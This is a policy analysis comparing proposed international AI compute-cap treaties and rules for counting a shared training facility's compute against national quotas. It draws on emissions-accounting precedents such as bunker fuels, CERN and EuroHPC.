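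The case for an exclusive international laboratory depends on its precautions working. They probably would work for training runs a little above 10^24 FLOP, since companies had trained dozens of models at that scale by 2025 without a catastrophe. But that record is equally a reason to let companies continue. An exclusive laboratory would matter most for systems much more capable than people, and there the critics have the better argument until somebody can say what a proof of safety would look like.

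The treaty text that Miotti helped draft in 2023 avoids the dispute. It bans training above a threshold without mentioning an exempt consortium, and it leaves an international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research to later negotiations.

### Exemptions for an activity

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, kept the 10^24 FLOP threshold but left out the exempt laboratory. Under Article IV of their draft, each state promises not to carry out a larger training run or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. If several states built a joint facility in Singapore and trained a model above the limit, Singapore would be in breach for permitting the run, and the other states arguably would be in breach for carrying it out.

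The draft also sets out the firmest response to a breach. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other states could respond with diplomacy, then sanctions, and eventually by disrupting the project. The paper treats a joint project as a rival approach and rejects it for now, but suggests the world might want one in place before lifting the ban.

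A joint facility could still exceed the threshold under one clause, which lets the coalition's technical body authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions. The clause exempts activities rather than institutions, so a shared laboratory would have to apply for each kind of work, as a company would.

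*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same limit and the same kind of exception, but a different body decides when the exception applies. A council of fifteen can authorise a run with a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and the other ten members are elected. In principle, the elected members could authorise a run that all five permanent members opposed. The five seem unlikely to sign such a treaty, which may be why the other version gives vetoes to the two leading AI powers.

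### A project that approves its rivals' runs

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, also proposes an exempt facility, but with a narrower membership. Its model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

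It is unclear how exclusive the project would be. In Forethought's summary, members agree to ban all frontier training outside it. The draft treaty in the appendix is looser and lets a member train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold, if the project approves and can verify that the model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research.

The project would set the compute threshold and decide who may exceed it, but would need no outside approval for its own training runs. Votes would be allocated by investment, giving the United States 52 per cent. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes for a list of major decisions, including choosing the company, releasing a model and enforcing the agreement. The list does not include setting the threshold or approving members' runs, so both seem to need only a simple majority. In that case, the United States could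 decide alone whether Britain or Japan may train a frontier model.

Under Forethought's draft, the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that disable the data centres, and each state would hold part of the encrypted model. These protections would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, but they would not limit how much compute the project used. A country outside the project that trained above the threshold without permission would lose its share of the profits and its access to AI-related trade, but the draft has no equivalent penalty for the project.

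*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an international agency monitor national regulation, while a separate partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies could carry out frontier runs. Separating the two removes MAGIC's conflict of interest, at least in principle. The agency's main sanction would be to bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. This would be weak against the United States as host, because American companies design most of those chips.

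### National caps and tradable permits

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario of how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until about 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, describes its central bargain, in which the two countries move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. Existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models there, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same rate. Alexander describes no joint laboratory above that ceiling.

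Plan A also comes closer than the other designs to a national quota. In a passage quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, participating countries limit their production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold growth a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, adds that governments auction permits for this capacity and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. In the scenario, a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

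This limit applies to total hardware, not to the number of operations used in training. It is extremely high by MAGIC's standard, because five billion H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a fifth of a second.

National caps bring back the problem of allocation. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because no formula suits both the United States and China. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on the number of robots each country already has. Kyoto's targets were based on existing levels, with 1990 emissions as the starting point. Other countries would get data centres on their own territory in return for following the rules, so negotiators would also have to decide whether the chips in those data centres counted towards the host's cap or the owner's.

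Under Plan A, each government would have a strong reason to police its own data centres, since the two powers could destroy each other's computing hardware if the deal collapsed. The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that the plan has too few measures between ordinary inspection and that threat. The plan has no procedure for states to decide which uses of compute to allow, and in one episode the outcome depends on a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better institution, but that even the loose version would improve on the present. That may be right, but the operators of a joint facility would have no designated body to ask for an exemption.

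The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes an aggregate cap on training compute. A regulator would limit the total compute for high-risk runs in a given period, and developers would hold tradable permits. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP at a multiplier of 0.5, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a multiplier of 2. Actual compute could therefore exceed the nominal cap if most developers received low multipliers.

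Under that scheme, a joint facility would presumably have to buy permits like any other developer. The developer, not a state, would be responsible for its compute, much as shipowners rather than flag states would pay under the IMO's Net-Zero Framework.

### A multinational developer without a cap

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, is addressed to "bridge powers", advanced countries other than the United States and China, which risk depending on models they don't control. It proposes that they pool money, specialised data and the costly first stage of training. They would also try to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited people in AI come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

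*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a joint developer that would reach the AI frontier and then keep up with it or pass it. The paper proposes no compute cap, so the developer would need no exemption. But if such a developer already existed when treaty talks on a cap began, its members would have a working laboratory to protect and would probably ask for an exemption.

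The table compares the four designs with the most definite rules for states and their companies.

| Design | Limit | Position of a joint facility | Who answers for its runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Per run, 10^24 FLOP | Exempt | The consortium |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Per run, 10^24 FLOP | Bound by the limit unless it obtains an exception | The states that run or host it |
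| Intelsat model (Forethought) | Per run, 10^27 FLOP | Exempt | The project, with a US voting majority |
| Plan A (*Introducing Plan A*) | Shared capability ceiling, plus national hardware caps | No joint facility; companies train | Each government, for its own data centres |

In both designs that exempt a facility from the compute cap, the facility also sets the cap for everyone else. Neither design attributes the facility's compute to a member state.

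### Support from governments

No government has proposed any of these designs as a treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Governments do jointly fund computing, such as Europe's EuroHPC, but not under a compute cap.

Governments agreed to other approaches in 2026. In September, all the G20 countries endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that advises governments not to create new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that 29 states, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to set up an international AI body, reviving a Chinese proposal.

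Russia and Brazil belong to the G20 too, so they endorsed the advice against new regulators and joined a new organisation in the same year. The two positions are compatible if the organisation promotes cooperation and does not regulate, but then it could not enforce a compute cap.

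## Four ways to enter a shared AI facility in the accounts

None of the designs in the previous section combines a joint facility with national quotas, so none settles whose quota the facility's compute would count against. Suppose a treaty caps training compute at 1,000 units a year and gives state A a quota of 400 units, B 300, C 200 and D 100. Each state uses its full quota. A, B and C then build a shared facility in D, which provides the site. They pay 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the cost, and the facility uses 100 units a year. If a unit is 10^25 FLOP, those 100 units are about what 32,000 H100 chips could do running at full speed all year.

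Emissions accounting suggests four rules for those 100 units. The table shows how much each state could still use at home under each rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Facility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the use among the funders | 350 | 270 | 180 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Charge the host | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Separate allowance inside the cap | 360 | 270 | 180 | 90 | 100 | 1,000 |
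| Separate allowance outside the cap | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |

The rules also differ in how easily a state can game them. Suppose state A moves 40 units of its own work, such as training a model for its tax office, from its national data centres to the facility.

### Dividing the use among the funders

Under this rule, all of the facility's compute counts in the accounts of the states that pay for it. D does best, because it hosts the facility and keeps its whole quota. If the facility uses 130 units instead of 100, the extra 30 add 15 units to A's account, 9 to B's and 6 to C's, and each of those states has to use less compute at home or exceed its quota.

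The climate counterpart is the 1997 rule that lets states divide a joint operation's emissions among their national totals. That rule has no default split for states that can't agree, whereas funding shares would provide one.

Fixed shares let A gain by moving work to the facility, though. When A moves its 40 units, the facility's use rises to 140. A's work at home falls by 40, but its charge for the facility rises by only 20, from 50 to 70. A can then start 20 units of new work, while B has to give up 12 units and C 8. The total stays at 1,000, but half of the tax model's 40 units now count against B and C.

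Charging each member for the work it runs would prevent this, because A's charge would rise by the full 40 units and A would gain nothing from the move. The facility would need to log which member each job belonged to. Work that belongs to all three, such as a jointly owned model, would still have to be divided by funding share.

Europe already keeps logs of this kind, but uses them to divide computing time rather than a quota. Under its 2021 EuroHPC regulation, the EU pays up to half the cost of the largest supercomputers and up to 35 per cent for mid-range ones, and gets computing time in the same proportion. The host state, or the group of states backing the machine, gets the rest and decides how to split it. Each site's contract must specify how the operator will account for users' time. The operator must also run a certified audit of that time and report on it to EuroHPC's governing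 board by 31 January each year. The board tracks how much of the EU's share goes to users in each participating state.

LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, works on this basis. EuroHPC has half of it, and ten countries share the other half in proportion to what each paid, according to LUMI's *Resource allocation*. Sweden contributed about 3.5 per cent of the funding and gets a corresponding share, according to NAISS, its national supercomputing organisation. The same formula applies to a new machine, LUMI-AI. Norway is paying 20.4 million euros towards a budget of just over 612 million, and Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* gives its share as just over 3 per cent.

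All users' jobs run on the same LUMI hardware, with no processors set aside for any country. Each project draws on an allocation of storage, CPU-hours and hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. A national share of LUMI therefore exists only in the accounts, as a share of a treaty facility's compute would.

The accounts can also trigger automatic consequences. Under a policy that LUMI (2026) applies on EuroHPC's instructions, a research project that has used no more than 40 per cent of its allocation after six months loses part of it, so one that started with a million GPU-hours would keep 600,000. A compute treaty would have to penalise overuse instead, but the software would need much the same records.

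EuroHPC is weaker evidence that states would accept the charge, because nobody's quota depends on its logs. Its members have good reason to check one another, since each wants the computing time it paid for, but none would lose anything if the whole machine did more work than a treaty allowed.

The newest European facilities would also be harder to divide. Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets EuroHPC support "AI gigafactories", which are meant to train very large models. The EU invited bids for seven of them in July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The EU may pay for up to 17 per cent of the computing equipment, member states must contribute at least as much, and a consortium that can include private companies pays the rest. Each public funder again gets computing time in proportion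 to its contribution.

A gigafactory's operator must report to EuroHPC's board each year, but only on the EU's share of computing time. If the EU and the host state each paid 17 per cent of the cost, the consortium would control the remaining 66 per cent of the time. A treaty would have to extend the reporting to the consortium's share and decide which state a private customer's training run belonged to. Shipping had the same problem of attribution in the 1990s with companies whose owner, manager and charterer were in three different countries.

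### Charging the host

Counting all 100 units in D, where the chips are, would be simpler. This rule needs only the site's total, which D's own inspectors could collect. Most of a national inventory follows the same territorial rule, as the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Greenhouse gas inventory* confirms for Switzerland.

A, B and C would keep their full quotas and also have use of the facility, while D would have nothing left for its own developers. D would also be responsible for any overrun, even if it had no vote on what was trained there. If A moved its 40 units, D's account would show 140 units against a quota of 100. A could then start 40 units of new work at home. The world total would rise to 1,040 units, and D would be the only state in breach.

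D could demand a veto over every job, but then the facility would hardly be shared. It could also ask for compensation. If the treaty let states transfer quota, A, B and C could give D 50, 30 and 20 units respectively, and the accounts would be the same as when the funders divide the use. So a host charge could work if the funders compensated D in quota, but they would still have to negotiate the same shares.

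CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has operated under a version of the host rule for decades. About two dozen states fund it, and its site crosses the border between Switzerland and France. Its agreements with the two hosts make its premises inviolable, so their officials can't enter without its consent. The agreements also give it immunity from lawsuits over its official work. These immunities prevent either host from controlling a laboratory that belongs to all the members.

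Both hosts still have to protect their residents from radiation. In 2010 CERN, France and Switzerland signed an agreement on radiation protection and safety. CERN kept the right to make its own safety rules, but it has to satisfy the French and Swiss regulators that its facilities are safe, and their inspectors visit the site. These visits don't breach CERN's immunity because it consented to them in advance. However, the regulators can't fine or prosecute CERN as a last resort, as they could the operator of a French power station.

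The territorial rule has no general exception for international organisations such as CERN, so Switzerland should count the greenhouse gases that escape from CERN on its side of the border, and France the rest. The two largest detectors are on different sides, ATLAS in Switzerland and CMS in France.

CERN reported direct emissions of 123,174 tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2021 and 184,173 tonnes in 2022, when its accelerators were restarting after a long shutdown. About 90 per cent of its direct emissions come from the experiments, which use fluorinated gases to detect particles and cool equipment. CERN's totals are not split between France and Switzerland, so outsiders cannot use them to check that the two countries' inventories together include every tonne.

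CERN has also set its own targets, presented at a staff meeting (CERN, 2024), to cut direct emissions to 28 per cent below the 2018 level by the end of its collider's third run and to 50 per cent below that level by 2030. If CERN misses these targets, no member state has to make up the difference. Members other than France and Switzerland count none of these emissions in their national totals, although they pay for most of the experiments that produce them.

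Two hosts tolerate this because the amounts are small. Even if Switzerland had counted all of CERN's emissions for 2022, they would have been less than half a per cent of its national total. In the invented example, the facility uses up all of D's quota, and a real training centre in a small country could easily do the same. CERN is a better precedent for letting inspectors into an international site than for counting the site in the host's total.

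### A separate allowance inside the cap

The treaty could set aside 100 units for the facility and share out the other 900. Every national quota would fall by a tenth and the total would stay at 1,000. B and C would keep as many units as they do when the funders divide the use, because each has the same share of the funding as of the cap. A would keep 10 more units than under that method, and D 10 fewer.

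Most of the world's nearly two hundred states would be worse off than D, because they would give up a tenth of their quotas for a facility they neither hosted nor funded. They might agree to this if the facility did safety research and published the results, but they would have little reason to if it trained commercial models for its members.

Like this rule, proportional allocation, an option considered in 1996, would have spread a common burden over all states in proportion to their national emissions. Britain's first five carbon budgets similarly set aside a reserve for aviation and shipping, but they did not limit those emissions to the reserve. A treaty would repeat that mistake if it subtracted 100 units from the quotas without limiting the facility to 100.

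With the limit in place, A's 40 units would have to displace joint work, shrinking the joint programme from 100 units to 60. A could then use the 40 units it had freed at home for something new. It would be doing 400 units of its own work, as if it had given up nothing for the facility. B and C would lose part of a programme they had contributed to, but the world total would not rise.

To catch this, the facility would have to record what each job was for as well as how much compute it used. The purpose would be hard to pin down, because A could describe its tax model as research on how governments use AI, and that might be true. Requiring the facility to give all its members every model it trains would make the trick less attractive.

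The facility is not a state and has no quota from which to repay an overrun, so the treaty would have to name someone responsible for it. States would at least notice a request to raise the facility's allowance, because it would reduce their own quotas. If the allowance grew to 759 units, only 241 would be left to divide and A's quota would fall from 360 to 96, so A would object long before that point.

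### A separate allowance outside the cap

Negotiators would find it easiest to leave the quotas unchanged and count the facility's 100 units in addition to them, just as bunker fuel emissions are counted separately from national totals. No government would have to give anything up, so none would have a reason of its own to vote against the facility.

The total in the first year would be 1,100 units. If the allowance stayed at 100 for good, there would be nothing wrong with this. It would be the same as a cap of 1,100 with the allowance inside it, and every state would have exactly the same quota. The trouble comes with growth, because no state loses anything when the facility expands. At 50 per cent a year, its use would rise like this:

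100 → 150 → 225 → 338 → 506 → 759

After four years the facility would use more than A, the largest state. After five years the world total would be about 1,759 units, and all four states could truthfully report that they had kept within their quotas. International aviation's emissions took all of the 1990s to grow as much as the facility's use would in one year.

Fifty per cent may well be too low. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, frontier training compute has historically doubled about every six months. There was no cap during that period, and a treaty might slow the technology down. But at that rate the facility would overtake all four states combined in less than two years.

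This rule would also reward moving work into the facility the most. A could shift its 40 units, fill the freed space at home with new work, and raise the total to 1,140 without affecting anyone else's account. B and C would soon copy it. A would only have to send data, whereas shipping companies that use Felixstowe to avoid the EU's carbon price have to send a ship there.

A move like this may not look like evasion. The gigafactory rules that the Council of the European Union adopted let a member state transfer some of its computing time to EuroHPC, after which that time counts as the EU's. The purpose is sensible, since the time goes mainly to start-ups and small companies. But if a treaty set quotas and left EuroHPC outside them, the same transfer would remove compute from a national account even though the machine still ran the same calculations.

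This rule needs the least data, because no quota depends on what the facility does. A treaty could still require the facility to publish its total, as Kyoto required for bunker fuel. But the total would have no ceiling, so no state could be held responsible for exceeding one.

### Metering a site that everyone knows about

An accountant could estimate the facility's compute in the way inventories estimate emissions from fuel:

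compute (FLOP) = chip-hours × FLOP per chip-hour

An H100 running at top speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Training runs often reach less than half of a chip's top speed, so this formula gives an upper limit. A treaty could count the upper limit anyway, so that inspectors wouldn't have to argue over how efficiently each job had run.

Data centres already count chip-hours to bill their customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable today. But the operator keeps them, so an inspector would want at least one measurement that the operator can't edit.

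Electricity is the obvious thing to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so the hypothetical facility would draw about 32 megawatts. If the meter showed 60, its operators would have to explain the difference. Joint institutions can manage this kind of monitoring. CERN tracks its electricity with 320 measuring devices, according to a talk to Swiss physicists (CERN, 2024).

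A power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study has measured how often it would raise a false alarm. This is a serious problem for inspectors looking for one forbidden run among thousands of legitimate jobs, but less so for a ceiling on a whole site's computing, because the treaty could count everything the chips do.

If the allowance covered only training, inspectors would also have to distinguish training from running finished models. In tests on systems whose users were not trying to hide anything, software has recognised training jobs with 95 per cent accuracy from their power use, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator that disguises its work.

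Counters on the chips would be better in principle. The H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters exist for debugging, and an operator could interfere with them through the chip's firmware. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up about half a per cent of an H100. The blocks would use up an allowance as the chip worked and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. No working prototype exists, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the feature.

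*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called "compute accounting", which depends less on new chips. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done. An inspector picks some entries and reruns the work they record on a computer both sides trust, to see whether it gives the declared results. The data centre then tries to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for it to have broken the rules.

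That last step is much easier under an aggregate limit than under a per-run threshold. Suppose inspectors at the hypothetical facility can account for 95 per cent of its chip-hours. The other 5 per cent could have produced 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be enough for fifty forbidden training runs under MAGIC's threshold of 10^24 FLOP but is at worst an error of 5 units in 100 under an annual allowance. Larger errors are accepted for some gases in emissions accounting.

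Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used, and that a computer trusted by rival governments would itself be hard to build. They also found that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a building, count the chips and install cameras need fewer sophisticated devices. A shared facility whose members have agreed to inspections is about the best case for this approach.

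Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect inspectors to be able to control a known site even if treaty limits fall, because somebody can always cut the power from a single point. Hidden sites are the weak part of any agreement, since satellites may miss data centres that draw less than 10 megawatts. If A wanted to cheat, it would therefore do better to use an undeclared building at home than to falsify the facility's log. Poor measurement would be a bad reason to leave the facility out of the accounts.

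### Five clauses and their costs

A treaty could give the facility a separate allowance and still settle all four questions this comparison began with, but it would need at least five clauses.

**A numerical ceiling.** The clause might read, "The facility shall use no more than 100 units in any year, for any purpose." The phrase "for any purpose" is included because exceptions are easy to foresee. The European Union can claim direct access to EuroHPC machines for health emergencies, other crises, and uses it considers essential to its security and defence. LUMI can also grant time outside the normal process for urgent simulations. A treaty facility would face the same requests, and the ceiling would do little to limit use if urgent work didn't count toward it.

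The drawback is lost flexibility. If the facility reached 100 units in October with a training run nearly finished, it would have to pause the run until January. It could hold a few units back to avoid this, but it would then do less research. The limit would also need regular revision. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that the MIRI draft cites, 100 units would achieve as much in the second year as 300 would have in the first.

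**An outside inspector.** The inspector would have to work for all the parties to the treaty, including those with no stake in the facility. Members would check that each got its fair share, but they might all accept a total that was too high. EuroHPC's rules already give several outside bodies access to its premises and data, including the EU's Court of Auditors and, in some cases, the participating states' audit authorities. These auditors protect the members' money, but a treaty could give compute inspectors the same access. It could also include consent to inspection in advance, as CERN's radiation agreement does, so that the facility could not later claim immunity.

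Inspection would reduce secrecy, which would be a serious loss for a facility designed like MAGIC. To rerun a training job, an inspector has to see the code and the data, and could leak them. Inspection also uses compute. If inspectors repeated 5 per cent of the facility's work, they would need 5 units, which the treaty would have to take from the facility's allowance or add to the cap.

**A state or group that is liable for overruns.** EuroHPC is a poor model because its regulation makes the joint undertaking "solely responsible for meeting its obligations", so a claimant can't pursue the member states instead. The regulation also exempts the undertaking from liability for damage a site's operator causes while running the machine. The gigafactory rules are more useful. When a gigafactory has sites in several countries, each host organisation is separately responsible for the EU money it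 receives, and the partners' founding agreement must set out how they will divide liability.

A, B and C could accept liability in proportion to their funding. The drafters would have to decide what happens if a state leaves. If each state is liable only for its own share and C withdraws, nobody covers C's 20 per cent. If all three are liable for the whole, A and B have to cover it, and a small state could have to pay for a large one.

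Either way, the members would have to agree on shares. Governments like a separate allowance largely because it avoids that negotiation, so they would probably resist this clause most. Agreeing on them would be somewhat easier than dividing every unit, since the shares would matter only in years when the facility exceeded its limit.

The host, D, needs its own duty because it controls the power supply. It could promise to cut the power when the inspector certifies that the facility has reached its ceiling. The members would then depend on D not to misuse the switch, which would give D the kind of influence that CERN's immunities exist to prevent. Requiring the inspector's certificate would reduce the danger.

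**An automatic deduction from members' quotas.** Suppose the facility uses 130 units in a year and the treaty copies Kyoto's penalty rate of 1.3. The members would lose:

30 × 1.3 = 39 units

If the penalty were divided in proportion to funding, A would lose 19.5 units of its next quota, B 11.7 and C 7.8. If the allowance was inside the cap, the world would have used 1,030 units in the first year and could use 961 in the second, slightly less over the two years than if everyone had stayed within their limits. The penalty would not require a vote, so A could not use its influence to block it.

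The deduction would sometimes be unfair, since C could lose compute that its universities were counting on even if it had voted against the work that caused the overrun. But the risk of that loss would give C a reason to watch the facility closely, which would help only if C could see the log and object in time. The treaty would also need a quick way to settle disputes over the inspector's figures, since a state could otherwise delay the deduction for years.

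A deduction also works only on states that stay in the treaty. Canada was far above its Kyoto target when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw from the Protocol, and it never incurred the penalty. The AI treaty could guard against this by holding back a few units of each member's quota until the inspector had approved the year's accounts. Members would then have less compute to plan with, even in years when the facility kept to its limit.

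**An expiry date.** EuroHPC's legal basis ends on 31 December 2033, and the EU has to act if it wants EuroHPC to continue. An allowance for a shared facility could lapse in the same way, for example after five years. An expiry date matters most if the allowance is outside the cap, because growth there doesn't count against any state's limit and no one would otherwise have a reason to reopen the subject.

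A short term would make the facility harder to finance. Under the gigafactory rules, the EU keeps its stake for at least five years, which suggests how long public funders expect to wait for a return. Renewal would also let every party demand something in exchange for its consent.

The parties therefore need to choose what happens on expiry as carefully as they choose the date. If the facility had to close, members would be under great pressure to renew on any terms, and renewal could become as routine as it has for the EU's exemption of long-haul flights. A better default would let the facility keep running but count its compute against the funders' quotas once the allowance lapsed. A would then lose 50 units, B 30 and C 20 until all the parties agreed on something else.

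## Whether a separate compute allowance would repeat the gap

A ceiling, an inspector and a penalty would all burden a shared facility, and a treaty would need them only if activities outside national accounts tend to escape control. Transport & Environment argued in 2009 that leaving bunker fuel out of national targets had weakened governments' incentive to restrict it. The UN climate secretariat had predicted this in 1994. Emissions from international flights have grown fast since then, but so has flying, and the growth alone doesn't show that the accounting rule contributed to it.

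### Counted and uncounted emissions

Domestic flights are the natural comparison because they burn the same fuel as international ones but count toward national totals. According to UNFCCC figures, emissions from international aviation in industrialised states rose by 48 per cent between 1990 and 2002. This figure excludes Russia, whose total emissions fell in those years, so the true rise may have been smaller. Domestic aviation emissions in the same states also rose until 2000. They then fell by about 7 per cent in two years, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the SARS outbreak, while international emissions stayed about level.

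Those years can't settle much, because Kyoto's binding targets did not begin until 2008. Before then, neither domestic nor international flights counted toward a binding target. Much of the growth in Europe's international aviation emissions also came before 2008, so leaving them out of the targets could not have caused it. Transport & Environment's *Greenhouse gas emissions from transport in the EU25* put the rise at 86 per cent by 2004.

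The table's European figures cover 1990 to 2023 and come from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. The world figures cover CO2 from 1990 to 2024 and come from EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), which uses a European Commission database. The domestic flight figure is a rough inference from the agency's other numbers, which imply about 11 million tonnes in 1990 and 13 million in 2023.

| Emissions | In a national total? | Change since 1990 |
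|---|---|---|
| EU domestic aviation | Yes | about +15% |
| EU international aviation | No | +124% |
| EU domestic shipping | Yes | −28% |
| EU international shipping | No | +21% |
| EU road transport | Yes | +22% |
| World international aviation | No | +136% |
| World international shipping | No | +88% |
| World fossil CO2 from all sources | Mostly | +75% |

European aviation is weaker evidence for the campaigners than it looks, because domestic and international flights serve different markets. Travellers can take a fast train from Paris to Lyon, but not to New York. Budget airlines grew mostly on routes between European countries after the EU opened its air market in the 1990s. Since 2012, the same carbon price has applied to flights from Paris to Nice and from Paris to Rome, although only emissions from the Nice flights count in France's total.

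The United States never had a binding Kyoto target, so it shows what happens when a state counts emissions without having to limit them. CO2 from its domestic commercial flights grew by about 18 per cent between 1990 and 2018, according to *How significant a source of emissions is air travel?* by C2ES, an American climate think tank. Figures in EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* (2020) imply that emissions from bunker fuel also rose by 18 per cent. But bunker fuel includes ship fuel, whose reported emissions in the United States had fallen by 59 per cent by 2002, so emissions from international flights probably grew much faster than those from domestic ones. ICAO influenced domestic flights too, because American regulators have traditionally waited for it to adopt an emission standard before setting an equivalent one at home, as C2ES's *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions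 from aircraft* explains.

Shipping fits the campaigners' claim less well. Since 2005 international shipping emissions have risen by 22 per cent, while total world emissions have risen by 32 per cent. No state had to count shipping emissions before or after 2005, so the accounting rule can't explain the slowdown. Larger ships, slower sailing and more expensive fuel probably can explain it. National figures for ship fuel are also an unreliable measure of anyone's effort to cut emissions. Between 1990 and 2002, American emissions from this fuel fell by 59 per cent, while those of the EU's then fifteen members rose by 35 per cent. Some of that difference may have come from ships changing where they refuelled.

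The UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) reports that national totals fell by 31 per cent across the industrialised states, excluding the United States, which had submitted no inventory. Emissions from these states' bunker fuel rose over the same period. But the fall in totals was 45 per cent in the former communist states, where much heavy industry collapsed in the 1990s, and 19 per cent in the others. Transport emissions that counted toward the totals also rose, by 7.6 per cent.

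Counting an activity's emissions obliged governments with targets to offset their growth, but did not make the activity shrink. Annual emissions from road transport in the EU rose by about 137 million tonnes between 1990 and 2023, and the EU still met its targets because power stations and factories cut far more. Annual emissions from international flights rose by about 68 million tonnes, and no government had to offset that increase. For the EU to offset it, its cuts in other emissions since 1990 would have had to be about 4 per cent larger. That would have been affordable, but would have made only a modest difference to the climate.

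Counting emissions without setting a target achieves even less. China's CO2 emissions have grown more than fivefold since 1990, and those of Türkiye, an industrialised state under the convention but without a Kyoto target, have grown by 155 per cent. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, publishes accounts that include international transport emissions in each country's total, but these accounts use a different standard from the UN inventories, and Kyoto's targets never applied to them.

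### Other reasons why emissions grew

International passenger traffic nearly doubled between 1990 and 2002, growing by 5.7 per cent a year. Emissions grew more slowly because airlines bought more efficient aircraft and filled more of the seats. With traffic growing at that rate, emissions would very likely have risen under any accounting rule.

Britain is a recent example. Its national total in 2024 was 53 per cent below 1990, according to the energy department's *2024 final greenhouse gas emissions statistics*. Emissions from international aviation fuel rose by 9 per cent that year and passed their 2019 level. AEF, a campaign group, found that airports handled fewer passengers overall than in 2019 but more on international routes, and attributed the higher emissions to larger planes flying further. The government announced in 2021 that it would count these emissions from 2033, but the announcement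 evidently hadn't slowed them yet.

The lack of cheap clean fuel is a stronger explanation, because it also accounts for differences among the sectors included in national totals. Power companies could replace coal with gas or wind. The European Environment Agency's *Key trends and drivers in GHG emissions in the EU* attributes much of the EU's progress to such changes, together with emissions trading and better efficiency. Emissions from electricity and heat have fallen by 58 per cent. Drivers had no comparable option until recently, and road emissions rose even though they counted towards national totals. Now that electric cars are spreading, member states expect road emissions to fall, while the agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from transport* shows the largest projected increases to 2030 in aviation and international shipping.

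Governments can require airlines to use cleaner fuel without changing the emissions accounts. Since 2025, EU law has required suppliers to make 2 per cent of the fuel at EU airports sustainable, rising to 70 per cent by 2050. The rule covers flights leaving the EU as well as flights within it. Defenders of the accounting explanation could fairly point out that nobody builds a plant for a fuel that nobody has to buy, and a rule like this creates the demand while leaving the accounts as they are.

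The tax exemption for aviation fuel is older than climate accounting. The Chicago Convention of 1944 forbids states to tax fuel already on board an aircraft when it lands. According to Transport & Environment, governments later widened this into a general exemption for international flights and wrote it into very many bilateral agreements. Transport & Environment also cites an OECD study, noted by the IPCC in 1999, which suggested that a levy raising fuel prices by 5 per cent a year could cut emissions by at least 30 per cent by 2020. If that estimate was roughly right, the lack of a tax may have mattered more than the exclusion of these emissions from national totals. A government that had to count the emissions would have had a reason to renegotiate the agreements, but it would have needed the consent of all its treaty partners.

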